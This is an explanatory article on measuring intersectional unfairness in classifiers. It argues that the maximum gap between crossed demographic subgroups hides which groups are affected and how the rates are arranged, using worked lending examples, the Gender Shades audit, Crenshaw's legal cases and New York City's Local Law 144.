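# Why the maximum gap between groups misses the structure of intersectional unfairness in classifiers

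## Classifiers, error rates and crossed demographic groups

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. A lender might use one to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and a hospital might use one to flag patients who need a second look. Such programs often make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, and the field that measures those differences is called group fairness. Intersectional unfairness appears when groups are defined by two or more attributes at once, so that an auditor compares Black women, white women, Black men and white men instead of only women and men. Auditors often summarize it with the maximum gap, which is the highest group rate minus the lowest. This leaves little else to report when there are only two groups, but with four or forty groups it still uses the rates of only two.

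### Four rates from one table

Suppose a lender's classifier has judged 100 women, and an auditor knows whether each would repay. "Would repay" is the positive label. Sorting the women by true label and the classifier's decision gives a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Classifier approves | Classifier refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Would not repay | 9 | 51 | 60 |
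| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of all the women that the classifier approves, which is 39 of 100, or 39%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share it approves of the women who would repay, which is 30 of 40, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share it approves of the women who would not repay, which is 9 of 60, or 15%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, which is 30 approvals plus 51 rejections out of 100, or 81%. The women's base rate, the share whose true label is positive, is 40% and does not depend on the classifier.

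The TPR directly captures the wrong done to a woman who would have repaid but is refused. Accuracy counts her refusal together with the lender's bad loans as errors, and a classifier that refused everybody would still be 60% accurate here. In practice, though, the TPR is harder to compute than the selection rate, because it requires true labels as well as decisions, and a real lender seldom learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

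### Two groups, one subtraction

The same classifier also judges 100 men, 60 of whom would repay. It approves 45 of those 60 and 6 of the other 40. The men's TPR is 75% and their false positive rate is 15%, the same as for the women. The men's selection rate is 51%.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the two groups to have the same selection rate. This classifier misses it by 12 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR, and the classifier meets it perfectly. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, write the equal opportunity difference between two groups as

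|P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = 0)|

where y is the true label, ŷ the classifier's label and a the group. Dropping the condition y = 1 from both terms gives the difference for demographic parity.

The two verdicts differ because the base rates differ. A group's selection rate equals its base rate times its TPR, plus the remaining share of the group times its false positive rate. For the women that is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.39, and for the men 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.51. Which verdict matters more depends on what one thinks of the labels. Someone who believes that past discrimination has lowered women's ability to repay has a reason to care about the 12-point gap, while someone who accepts the labels as they stand will be more content with equal opportunity. An auditor can't settle this by calculation, but after choosing a criterion, the auditor only has to subtract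 one group's rate from the other's.

### Crossing attributes

A marginal group is everyone who shares a value on one attribute, such as all women or all Black people. A subgroup is everyone who shares a value on every attribute under consideration, such as Black women when the attributes are race and sex. Each person belongs to one marginal group per attribute and to exactly one subgroup. Gohar and Cheng (2023) call marginal groups "independent groups" in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*.

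The number of subgroups doubles with each two-valued attribute, so n such attributes give 2ⁿ subgroups. K subgroups give K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, since each subgroup pairs with K − 1 others and that counts every pair twice.

| Two-valued attributes | Subgroups | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 32 | 496 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 |

Real attributes often have more than two values, which increases the number of subgroups and pairs. Crossing six racial categories, two sexes and four age bands yields 48 subgroups and 1,128 pairs.

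A single subtraction can no longer summarise the K rates, so someone has to choose a rule that turns them into one number. Monnier and colleagues call this rule a meta-metric, a term they take from Lum and colleagues, who distinguish it from the base metric. The base metric is the rate computed within each subgroup, such as the TPR. Choosing either one involves a judgement about what fairness requires, but fairness researchers have argued at length about base metrics and mostly accepted a default meta-metric without debate. In the work that Monnier and colleagues reviewed, that default is nearly always some form of worst-case disparity.

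For four subgroups, it is better to print the whole table of rates than to condense it into a single score. But a developer who must pick one of fifty candidate models, or a regulator who wants a threshold, will ask for a single score, and a training procedure that penalises unfairness needs one. The meta-metrics that Monnier and colleagues consider are rules for condensing the rates, and they all agree when every subgroup has the same rate. When the rates differ, one model can be fairer than another under one rule and less fair under a different rule.

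Much of the field does not yet test classifiers on crossed groups, so it has not had to choose how to measure unfairness across them. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) reviewed 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Sixteen of the algorithms could handle anything beyond a two-valued attribute, but only seven of the papers reported results on more than one attribute.

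### The General Motors case

The concern with crossed groups came to machine learning from employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that American courts handled discrimination along a "single axis", race or sex, and so failed people whose disadvantage came from the combination of the two. She based the argument on three lawsuits by Black women, the best known of which concerned the General Motors assembly plant in St. Louis.

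The Eighth Circuit's appeals opinion in that case, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), gives the hiring and layoff figures. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired six Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. At the end of 1973, Black women made up 155 of roughly 8,500 employees. When a recession followed, the company cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 in January 1974, using a "last hired, first fired" rule to lay off everyone who had joined after May 24, 1968. The layoffs included every Black woman except the janitor.

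Five of the women sued on behalf of Black women specifically. The trial court would hear a claim about race or a claim about sex, "but not a combination of both". The judge noted that General Motors had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and concluded that the seniority rule could not be perpetuating past sex discrimination. Crenshaw pointed out that those earlier women were white. The judge thought the race claim viable but dismissed it without ruling on its merits, wanting it to join another suit over the company's treatment of Black workers in general. Neither claim led to a ruling on how the company had treated Black women in particular. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions, it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back.

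Crenshaw argued that such rulings used white women's experience as the standard for sex discrimination and Black men's as the standard for race discrimination, so Black women were protected only to the extent that their experience matched one or the other. An auditor who checks only the rate for women and the rate for Black people, and finds both acceptable, is repeating the trial court's method.

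Another of Crenshaw's cases shows how small numbers can make discrimination against a crossed group hard to prove, a problem that also arises in statistics. At Hughes Helicopters in the late 1970s, white men held between 70.3% and 76.8% of first-level supervisory posts, Black men between 8.9% and 10.9%, white women between 1.8% and 3.3%, and Black women between 0% and 2.2%. The plaintiff, a Black woman named Moore, could not use the figures for all women or for all Black workers, because the court would not let her represent either group. She could use only the figures for Black women, who were so few that promoting two would have brought their share up to the expected level. The court did not accept a shortfall of two people as proof of discrimination.

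Tables of subgroup rates address only part of Crenshaw's argument. She did not think that adding Black women to a framework designed without them would solve the problem, and she wanted the framework itself rethought. Wang and colleagues, who work with such tables, similarly concede that quantitative work will always be limited in one respect, because a rate treats everyone in a subgroup as alike.

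### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) brought crossed groups to wide attention in machine learning. The study tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label the face in a photograph as female or male. The tests took place in April and May 2017.

Existing collections of test photographs were of little use for this purpose. In one US government benchmark of 500 people, 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen for the high share of women in their parliaments and for the contrast in skin tone. A dermatologist assigned each person's final skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, with types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Each person was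 labeled female or male based on name, title and appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru called this two-way division reductionist but followed it because the products used only those two labels. Each of the four subgroups had about 270 to 385 people.

The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that the programs mislabelled.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
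| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The base metric is the error rate, which is 100% minus accuracy. A true positive rate (TPR) for each subgroup would make no sense, because the programs predict sex and sex is also one of the attributes that form the subgroups, so everyone in a subgroup has the same true label.

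Microsoft's 10.7% error rate for women describes neither darker nor lighter women well, because the program failed on about one in five darker women and fewer than one in fifty lighter women. Darker women were 21.3% of the people in the photographs but accounted for between 61.0% and 72.4% of the errors, depending on the program. IBM and Face++ had almost the same gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups, 34.4 and 33.8 percentage points, yet darker men had the second-highest error rate at IBM and the lowest at Face++.

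Poor photographs might have explained some of this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by looking only at the South African portraits, which had consistent image quality and varied skin types. In that subset, the error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, and Microsoft's classifier made no errors on anyone else. These results weaken the image-quality explanation but don't establish that skin tone was the cause. They thought darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were scarce in the training data.

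The 2017 figures do not describe later products. When Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, ran the same portraits through newer software, Microsoft's program classified 95.9% of darker women correctly and did worst on darker men, at 93.4%. They suspected that companies had by then trained on these images, which had become famous. On a separate collection of police photographs, though, African-American women had the lowest accuracy in all three programs tested, from 96.3% for Microsoft's to 82.8% for a classifier that Qiu and colleagues had trained themselves. *Saving Face* (2020) reported larger disparities in gender classification at Clarifai, which earlier audits had not covered, than at Microsoft and Amazon, which had been audited before. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), every system did worse on women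 than on men, and worse on women from the Global South than on women from the Global North.

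## How the maximum gap is computed and what it guarantees

An auditor computes the maximum gap from counts. Suppose the lender's auditor now has a larger batch of applicants, 500 of whom would repay, and groups them by both race and sex. The table omits applicants who would not repay because a TPR doesn't depend on them.

| | Would repay | Classifier approves | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |
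| White women | 150 | 120 | 0.80 |
| Black men | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Black women | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 500 | 390 | 0.78 |

Four subgroups make six pairs, and the six differences are 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The largest, between white men and Black women, is the maximum gap. With r_g standing for the TPR of subgroup g,

maximum gap = max |r_g − r_h| over all pairs g, h = max r_g − min r_g

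The largest gap between any two subgroups equals the highest rate minus the lowest, because no two rates can be further apart. An auditor with 48 subgroups therefore only needs to find the highest and lowest rates, instead of computing all 1,128 pairwise differences.

Researchers use both forms. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) defines disparity as the highest value minus the lowest, using Black men, white men, Black women and white women as example groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) starts from the pairs and extends the idea to classifiers with more than two labels. It finds the largest difference for each combination of true and predicted label, then keeps the largest of those. A hospital program that sorts patients into three levels of urgency has nine such combinations, and its score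 comes from one pair of subgroups in one of them.

### Ratios, logarithms and distance from the overall rate

Some auditors divide instead of subtracting. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, call the result the min-max ratio:

min-max ratio = min r_g / max r_g

A ratio of 1 means that all the subgroups have the same rate. The lender's ratio is 0.60 / 0.85, or 0.71. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of another's is evidence of adverse impact. The lender's 0.71 does not breach this rule because it is not a ratio of selection rates, but many researchers apply the 80% threshold to other rates.

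Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, extended the four-fifths rule to crossed subgroups and replaced its fixed threshold with a sliding scale. Under their definition, a classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of subgroups g and h,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(ŷ = y | g) / P(ŷ = y | h) ≤ e^ε

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two subgroups' rates, which equals the log of the highest rate minus the log of the lowest. It is 0 when all the subgroups have the same rates, and the four-fifths threshold corresponds to ln(1/0.8), or 0.2231.

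The name comes from differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without revealing much about any one person. The fairness version similarly ensures that someone who sees only the lender's decision can revise the odds that an applicant belongs to one subgroup rather than another by at most a factor of e^ε. It also limits economic disparities, since for any non-negative values assigned to the outcomes, the average value for one subgroup is at most e^ε times the average for another. Even so, Foulds and colleagues point out that at ε = ln 3 a lender could approve white men three times as often as white women.

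Because the definition covers every outcome, ε can be much larger than it would be for the favorable outcome alone. Foulds and colleagues give the example of an invented university whose admission rates for four race-and-gender subgroups range from 68.8% to 93.1%. The admission rates alone would give an ε of 0.30, but the refusal rates range from 6.9% to 31.3%, a factor of 4.5, so ε is 1.511.

*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) adapts the definition to other base metrics, including the TPR. The TPR version compares only approvals among people whose true label is positive. For the lender it gives ln(0.85 / 0.60), or 0.35. This is the negative logarithm of the min-max ratio, so either number can be computed from the other.

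A further variant is the one-vs-mean comparison, which sets each subgroup against the whole population. If r̄ is the overall TPR,

largest deviation = max |r_g − r̄|

The lender's overall TPR is 0.78. White men are 0.07 above it, white women 0.02 above, Black men 0.08 below and Black women 0.18 below, so the largest deviation is 0.18. Wang and colleagues object that comparing subgroups with the overall rate will flag minorities far more often than majorities, because a large group pulls the overall rate towards its own. If nearly all the creditworthy applicants were white men, the overall TPR would be close to 0.85 and their deviation close to zero, however the classifier treated them. The maximum gap avoids this problem because it does not depend on subgroup size.

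### When the difference and the ratio disagree

Consider one classifier with TPRs of 0.1 and 0.2 for two subgroups, and another with TPRs of 0.8 and 0.9.

| TPRs | Difference | Ratio of TPRs | Ratio of miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The difference in TPR is the same for both classifiers. By the ratio of TPRs, the first is much worse, because creditworthy people in one subgroup are approved half as often as those in the other. But by the ratio of miss rates, the second is worse. The miss rate is the share of creditworthy people whom the classifier refuses, or 100% minus the TPR, and for the second classifier it is 20% in one subgroup and 10% in the other. An auditor who reports a ratio therefore has to state whether it compares approvals or refusals, while the difference is the same size for both.

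An example from Ghosh and colleagues (2021) shows how large this effect can be. They examined a classifier that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, using data from the Law School Admission Council. Their base metric was the false negative rate, or miss rate, which here is the share of passing students whom the classifier had predicted would fail.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
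| Asian | 0.24% | 1.95% |
| Black | 3.87% | 6.53% |
| Hispanic | 0.72% | 2.68% |
| White | 0.38% | 1.49% |

The rate was 0.63% for all women and 1.74% for all men, which suggests that the classifier served women better. It did so within each racial group, but Black women had a rate more than twice that of white men. The overall figures for women and men could not show this difference.

The lowest false negative rate divided by the highest is about 0.037. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the classifier fails to achieve intersectional fairness because this ratio is far from 1. The TPRs for the same students run from 93.5% to 99.8%, a ratio of 0.94, which would be well above an 80% threshold. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is 6.3 percentage points in both cases. Both ratios are informative, since a Black man who passed was 27 times as likely as an Asian woman who passed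 to have been predicted to fail, and the classifier was still right about more than 93% of the Black men who passed.

Ratios of rare events are also sensitive to small changes. If the rate for Asian women had been 0.12% instead of 0.24%, the ratio would have halved, while the difference would have grown by only 0.12 percentage points. The difference is usually the safer choice for an auditor who has to pick one. The ratio is more useful when the outcome is rare and its relative frequency matters most, as with wrongful arrests.

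### What a small maximum gap guarantees

A limit on the maximum gap applies to every pair of subgroups. If the maximum gap is 0.05, then by definition no two subgroups differ by more than 5 percentage points, however many subgroups there are. The average gap gives no such guarantee. If 47 subgroups have a TPR of 0.80 and the 48th has a TPR of 0.30, only 47 of the 1,128 pairs show any difference, so the average gap is about 0.02 even though the maximum gap is 0.50.

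The limit also covers the marginal groups. Of the 200 women who would repay, 150 are white and 50 are Black, so the TPR for all women is

(150/200) × 0.80 + (50/200) × 0.60 = 0.75

In general, the TPR of a marginal group M is a weighted average of the TPRs of the subgroups inside it:

r_M = Σ w_g r_g

where w_g is subgroup g's share of the people in M whose true label is positive. The weights are never negative and they add up to 1. A weighted average of this kind can't be lower than the lowest rate that goes into it or higher than the highest. Every marginal TPR therefore lies between the lowest and highest subgroup TPRs, and no two marginal TPRs can be further apart than the maximum gap. The lender's TPR is 0.75 for women and 0.80 for men, a gap of 0.05. It is 0.83 for white applicants and 0.67 for Black applicants, a gap of 0.16. Both are below 0.25. The same argument works for selection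 rates, false positive rates and accuracy, with different people supplying the weights.

Foulds and colleagues proved this result for differential fairness, and Morina and colleagues extended it to the TPR version. It holds even under Simpson's paradox, where a comparison changes direction when groups are combined. At the invented university, gender A has a higher admission rate than gender B within each race but a lower one overall, because 263 of gender A's 350 applicants belong to the race with the lower admission rates. The ε is 1.511 for the subgroups defined by both gender and race, 0.2329 for gender alone and 0.8667 for race alone. The corresponding gaps in admission rate are 24.4, 4.6 and 16.2 percentage points.

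An auditor needs to check only the subgroups defined by all the attributes, because a limit on the gap among them also holds for the groups defined by fewer attributes. Five two-valued attributes produce 32 such subgroups, but 242 groups if the auditor also counts those defined by one to four of the attributes. For ten attributes, the figures are 1,024 and 59,048.

Small gaps between marginal groups do not guarantee small gaps between subgroups. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a test that every Black man and every white woman passes and that every Black woman and every white man fails. If the four subgroups are equal in size, the pass rate is one half among women, men, Black candidates and white candidates. Both marginal gaps are therefore 0, but the maximum gap between subgroups is 1. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts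 to fix a result. An auditor who checks the subgroups has a limit on both the subgroup gaps and the marginal gaps.

The maximum gap is also tied to the largest deviation from the overall rate. Call that deviation D. The distance from the lowest rate to the highest is the distance from the lowest up to r̄ plus the distance from r̄ up to the highest, and neither part can exceed D:

max r_g − min r_g = (max r_g − r̄) + (r̄ − min r_g) ≤ 2D

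Since r̄ is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, D can't exceed the maximum gap either. The maximum gap therefore lies between D and 2D. For the lender, 0.25 lies between 0.18 and 0.36. If an audit reports only that every subgroup is within 5 points of the overall rate, the upper limit implies that no two subgroups are more than 10 points apart. Two subgroups can be exactly 10 points apart only if the overall rate is midway between their rates.

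All of these results follow arithmetically from the rates in the table. They hold for the wider population only to the extent that the auditor has estimated that population's rates well, which is difficult for small subgroups.

### The argument from the worst-off

There is also a moral argument for looking at the worst case. The philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Ghosh and colleagues cite Rawls as the inspiration for their ratio, and Grazioso and colleagues do the same for their maximum difference, on the grounds that a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the most disadvantaged group.

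The maximum gap is appealing because similar rates among other groups cannot offset one group's disadvantage. A creditworthy Black woman who is refused a loan gains nothing from white women and Black men having similar rates, yet an average gap would let their similarity offset her disadvantage. The maximum gap also does not discount a subgroup for being small. Some measures multiply each subgroup's deviation by its share of the population, which can make severe mistreatment of a tiny group look negligible. Monnier and colleagues think the field turns to the worst case too automatically, but they accept that it may be the right choice in settings such as healthcare.

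But Rawls's principle concerns how well the worst-off fare, while the maximum gap measures how far they are from the best-off. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) distinguishes the Rawlsian rule, which judges a system by the utility of its worst-off group, from principles that require equality. Suppose the lender could switch to a classifier whose four TPRs all lay between 0.50 and 0.55. The maximum gap would fall from 0.25 to 0.05 or less. But the TPR for Black women, the worst-off group, would also fall, from 0.60 to 0.55 at best, so a follower of Rawls would keep the old classifier.

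Wang and colleagues suggest connecting the two ideas by treating each pair of subgroups as a person whose welfare falls as the gap between the subgroups grows. Minimising the maximum gap then amounts to helping the worst-off person. The mathematics is correct, but the classifier makes decisions about individual people, not pairs of subgroups. Rawls's argument gives an auditor a good reason to report the lowest subgroup rate. It supports shrinking the maximum gap only when this is done by raising that rate.

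### The maximum gap in current practice

Fairlearn, an open-source library for measuring and reducing unfairness in classifiers, makes the maximum gap easy to compute. Users can supply several attributes at once and get a rate for each crossed subgroup. The function "difference", with the setting "between_groups", then returns the largest difference between those rates.

The worked example in Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* also shows that the maximum gap can depend on very little data. It splits 18 made-up people into six subgroups of two to six people, with TPRs from 0 to 1, so the maximum gap is 1, the largest possible. The subgroup with a TPR of 1 and the two subgroups with a TPR of 0 each contain only one person whose true label is positive. Fairlearn's developers strongly advise users to print the number of people next to every rate.

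Research papers continue to rely on the worst case. In their 2023 survey, Gohar and Cheng observed that existing definitions of intersectional fairness all depended on the most disadvantaged subgroup, but differed in how they identified and limited the subgroups to consider. In *APFEx*, Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025) evaluate a training method by reporting the largest differences in true positive rate and selection rate across crossed subgroups. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses differential fairness to measure the worst gap between subgroups in chatbots' answers to multiple-choice questions, and measures overall disparity separately. Grazioso and colleagues (November 2026) still describe the largest absolute disparity as the common approach. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), however, criticises the highest-to-lowest ratio because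 it requires a rate for every subgroup, including those with very little data.

New York City has put a version of the ratio into law. Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to obtain a bias audit before they use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Under rules the city adopted in April 2023, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor then divides each rate by that of the most-selected category to get an "impact ratio". The smallest impact ratio among the crossed categories is the min-max ratio of Ghosh and colleagues, with the selection rate as the base metric. Employers must publish the ratios for all the categories, though, not just the smallest.

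The 2023 rules let auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must explain why and still report its selection rate and number of applicants. This spares employers from alarming ratios based on only a few people, but it also lets the smallest intersectional groups drop out of the comparison that the law was meant to require. The rules set no minimum impact ratio, so a ratio below four-fifths does not by itself violate Local Law 144, although federal discrimination law still applies.

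Enforcement began on 5 July 2023 (Mobley and Flanagan, *New York City set to enforce AI law*, 2023) and has been weak. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller judged the city's work "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The failings included inadequate reviews of the bias audits. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

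## What the maximum gap leaves out

Wang and colleagues criticize the maximum gap using an example with three groups. One classifier has true positive rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 for the groups, and another has rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. Both have a maximum gap of 0.7. People in the middle group who deserve a positive label are three times as likely to get it from the second classifier, but an auditor who sees only the maximum gap can't tell them apart.

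The problem grows with the number of subgroups, K. The maximum gap depends only on the highest and lowest rates, and the other K − 2 can lie anywhere between them without changing it. The share of rates left out is therefore (K − 2)/K, which is 33% for three subgroups, 50% for four, 75% for eight and 96% for 48. With 48 subgroups, a maximum gap of 0.30 could mean that the classifier serves one subgroup badly or that it serves 47 of them badly.

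For example, the IBM and Face++ programs in *Gender Shades* had nearly equal maximum gaps but very different error rates for darker men.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), Lum and colleagues reviewed how papers and software tools summarize differences between groups. The papers used the largest or the average deviation from average performance, or some comparison of the highest rate with the lowest. Only the average deviation takes every group into account. They found nobody using the variance, the standard measure of spread in statistics.

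### Four grids with the same maximum gap

Suppose a lender is considering four classifiers and tests each on 100 creditworthy applicants from each of four subgroups. Because the subgroups are equal in size, the TPR for a marginal group is the average of its two subgroups' TPRs. In Grid A, for example, the TPR is (0.90 + 0.75)/2 = 0.825 for men and (0.75 + 0.60)/2 = 0.675 for women, a gap of 0.15.

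| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Grid B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Grid C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid D | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |

The maximum gap is 0.30 in every row. Ratios don't distinguish the rows either, since the lowest TPR divided by the highest is always 0.67 and the highest miss rate is always four times the lowest.

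In Grid A, the disadvantages add up. The TPR is 0.15 lower for women than for men of the same race, and 0.15 lower for Black applicants than for white applicants of the same gender, so it is 0.30 lower for Black women than for white men. The lender can address the two disadvantages separately. For example, if the classifier were penalizing career breaks, and fixing this removed the whole loss for women, the maximum gap would fall to 0.15.

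Grids A and B have the same maximum gap and the same two marginal gaps, so an auditor who reports all three can't tell the grids apart. But in Grid B the classifier treats white men, white women and Black men equally well, and treats only Black women worse. A programme for women in general would have nothing to correct for white women. The lender has to find out what goes wrong for Black women specifically.

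Grid D has only a racial gap, so work on sex differences wouldn't help. In Grid C, white women and Black men do badly, while Black women do as well as white men. Lowering the approval threshold for all women would help white women, but it would also lower it for Black women, who don't need the change, and would do nothing for Black men.

These rates show the lender where to look, but not the cause. More data on Black women might help with Grid B, but an experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the benefit depends on the task. Using US Census data, they trained each model on a same-sized sample from a single subgroup, then tested it on Black women. They scored the models by AUC, the percentage of the time that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

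For predicting income, the source of the training data hardly mattered. The model trained on data from Black women scored 75, and the others scored between 75 and 77. For predicting commutes of more than 20 minutes, the model trained on data from Black women scored 67, and the others scored between 59 and 64. Even the best mixture of data from Black men and white women still scored lower than data from Black women. For predicting public health insurance coverage, such a mixture did nearly as well. The results are noisy, but they imply that a lender could spend heavily on new data and gain little.

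### The values in the middle

Suppose the lender is using the classifier in Grid D and fixes the problem that lowered the TPR for Black men. Their TPR rises from 0.60 to 0.90, which turns Grid D into Grid B. Thirty more of every 100 creditworthy Black men now get loans, but the maximum gap is still 0.30. It would also stay at 0.30 if a later update undid the fix.

The maximum gap also leaves out the number of people harmed. With 100 creditworthy applicants in each subgroup, the classifier wrongly refuses 70 people in Grid B and 100 in each of the other grids. The number of subgroup pairs that differ by the full 0.30 also varies, from one of the six pairs in Grid A to three in Grid B and four in each of Grids C and D. Monnier and colleagues likewise found, using invented profiles whose rates all ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, that the maximum gap was the same whether one subgroup stood apart or all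 four were spread out.

### The identity of the worst-off

The maximum gap stays the same when two subgroups trade rates. If white men in Grid B had a TPR of 0.60 and Black women had 0.90, the maximum gap would still be 0.30. Wang and colleagues point out that swapping the labels "Black female" and "white male" doesn't affect the metric, which they find surprising for a field that claims to take the history of oppressed groups seriously.

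Even with two groups, the maximum gap doesn't show which group is worse off. Suppose women are 0.30 behind men, and a developer trying to close the gap overcorrects, so that men end up 0.30 behind women. The maximum gap is still 0.30 because it is an absolute difference.

The maximum gap ignores which group is behind, but that affects how much harm a gap does. This is true even if it is reasonable to tolerate the same size of gap for every group, since a creditworthy white man who is refused a loan has a grievance too. Wang and colleagues argue that small gaps compound when many algorithms put the same group behind, and in their experiments the subgroup with the lowest base rate tended to stay near the bottom even after training had shrunk the maximum gap. If ten lenders all disadvantage Black women, a Black woman will face the same problem at every one, whereas if each lender disadvantaged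 a different subgroup, a refused applicant could try elsewhere. Each lender's maximum gap may be no larger in the first case than in the second.

Applying the law also requires knowing who is affected. Under the European Union directives that Grazioso and colleagues discuss, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A maximum gap of 0.30, reported without the groups it compares, does not identify those people.

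Wang and colleagues also criticize how the maximum gap selects its two subgroups. Social scientists who study intersectionality usually choose their comparisons deliberately, for example between working-class women and working-class men. The maximum gap compares whichever two subgroups have the highest and lowest rates, and these may change from one version of a classifier to the next. Always comparing with white men would keep the comparison stable, but Wang and colleagues warn that this can reinforce the idea that white men are the norm.

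### The arrangement of the values

Grids C and D both contain the values 0.60, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.90. Any summary that ignores which subgroup has which value therefore gives both grids the same score. This includes the maximum gap, the average gap and the variance. Weighting by subgroup size doesn't distinguish the grids either, because all the subgroups are the same size.

Two values of 0.90 and two of 0.60 can fill the table in six ways. The result can be a racial gap against Black or white applicants, a sex gap against women or men, or a crossed pattern that harms either white women and Black men or white men and Black women. Each is a different finding about a lender, but a summary without group labels is the same for all six.

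A single-number summary can still use the labels. Monnier and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a gap between two subgroups when they differ on more attributes. Suppose a gap counts once if the subgroups differ only in race or only in sex, and twice if they differ in both. The weighted gaps add up to 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 for Grid C, and to 2 × 0.30 + 2 × 2 × 0.30 = 1.8 for Grid D. The two grids get different scores, but a pure sex gap of the same size would also score 1.8.

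Kanubala and Valera define legal terms for these arrangements in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (2025). By their definitions, Grid D shows single-axis discrimination, Grid A multiple discrimination, Grid C intersectional discrimination, and Grid B compounded discrimination, which combines separate effects of race and sex with an interaction between them. Kanubala and Valera generated artificial loan datasets with each kind of bias and applied common fairness metrics, including one based on the lowest rate divided by the highest. The scores rose as the bias grew stronger, whether the effects of race and sex were additive or came only from their combination. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from a score which kind of discrimination was present, and Kanubala and Valera warn that this can lead to a wrong diagnosis and a misguided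 remedy.

The metrics also gave higher scores to the additive dataset than to the intersectional one, which Kanubala and Valera take as evidence that the metrics are more sensitive to additive bias. This is less convincing, because the gaps between subgroups were not equally large in the two datasets. The four grids do have equal maximum gaps, so the maximum gap gives additive and intersectional bias the same score there.

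### Fairness gerrymandering

Grid C is a mild case of fairness gerrymandering, in which equal marginal rates hide unequal subgroup rates. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and stressed that it can arise by accident as well as by design. In the paper's experiments, standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often met their targets for marginal groups but left substantial unfairness between subgroups.

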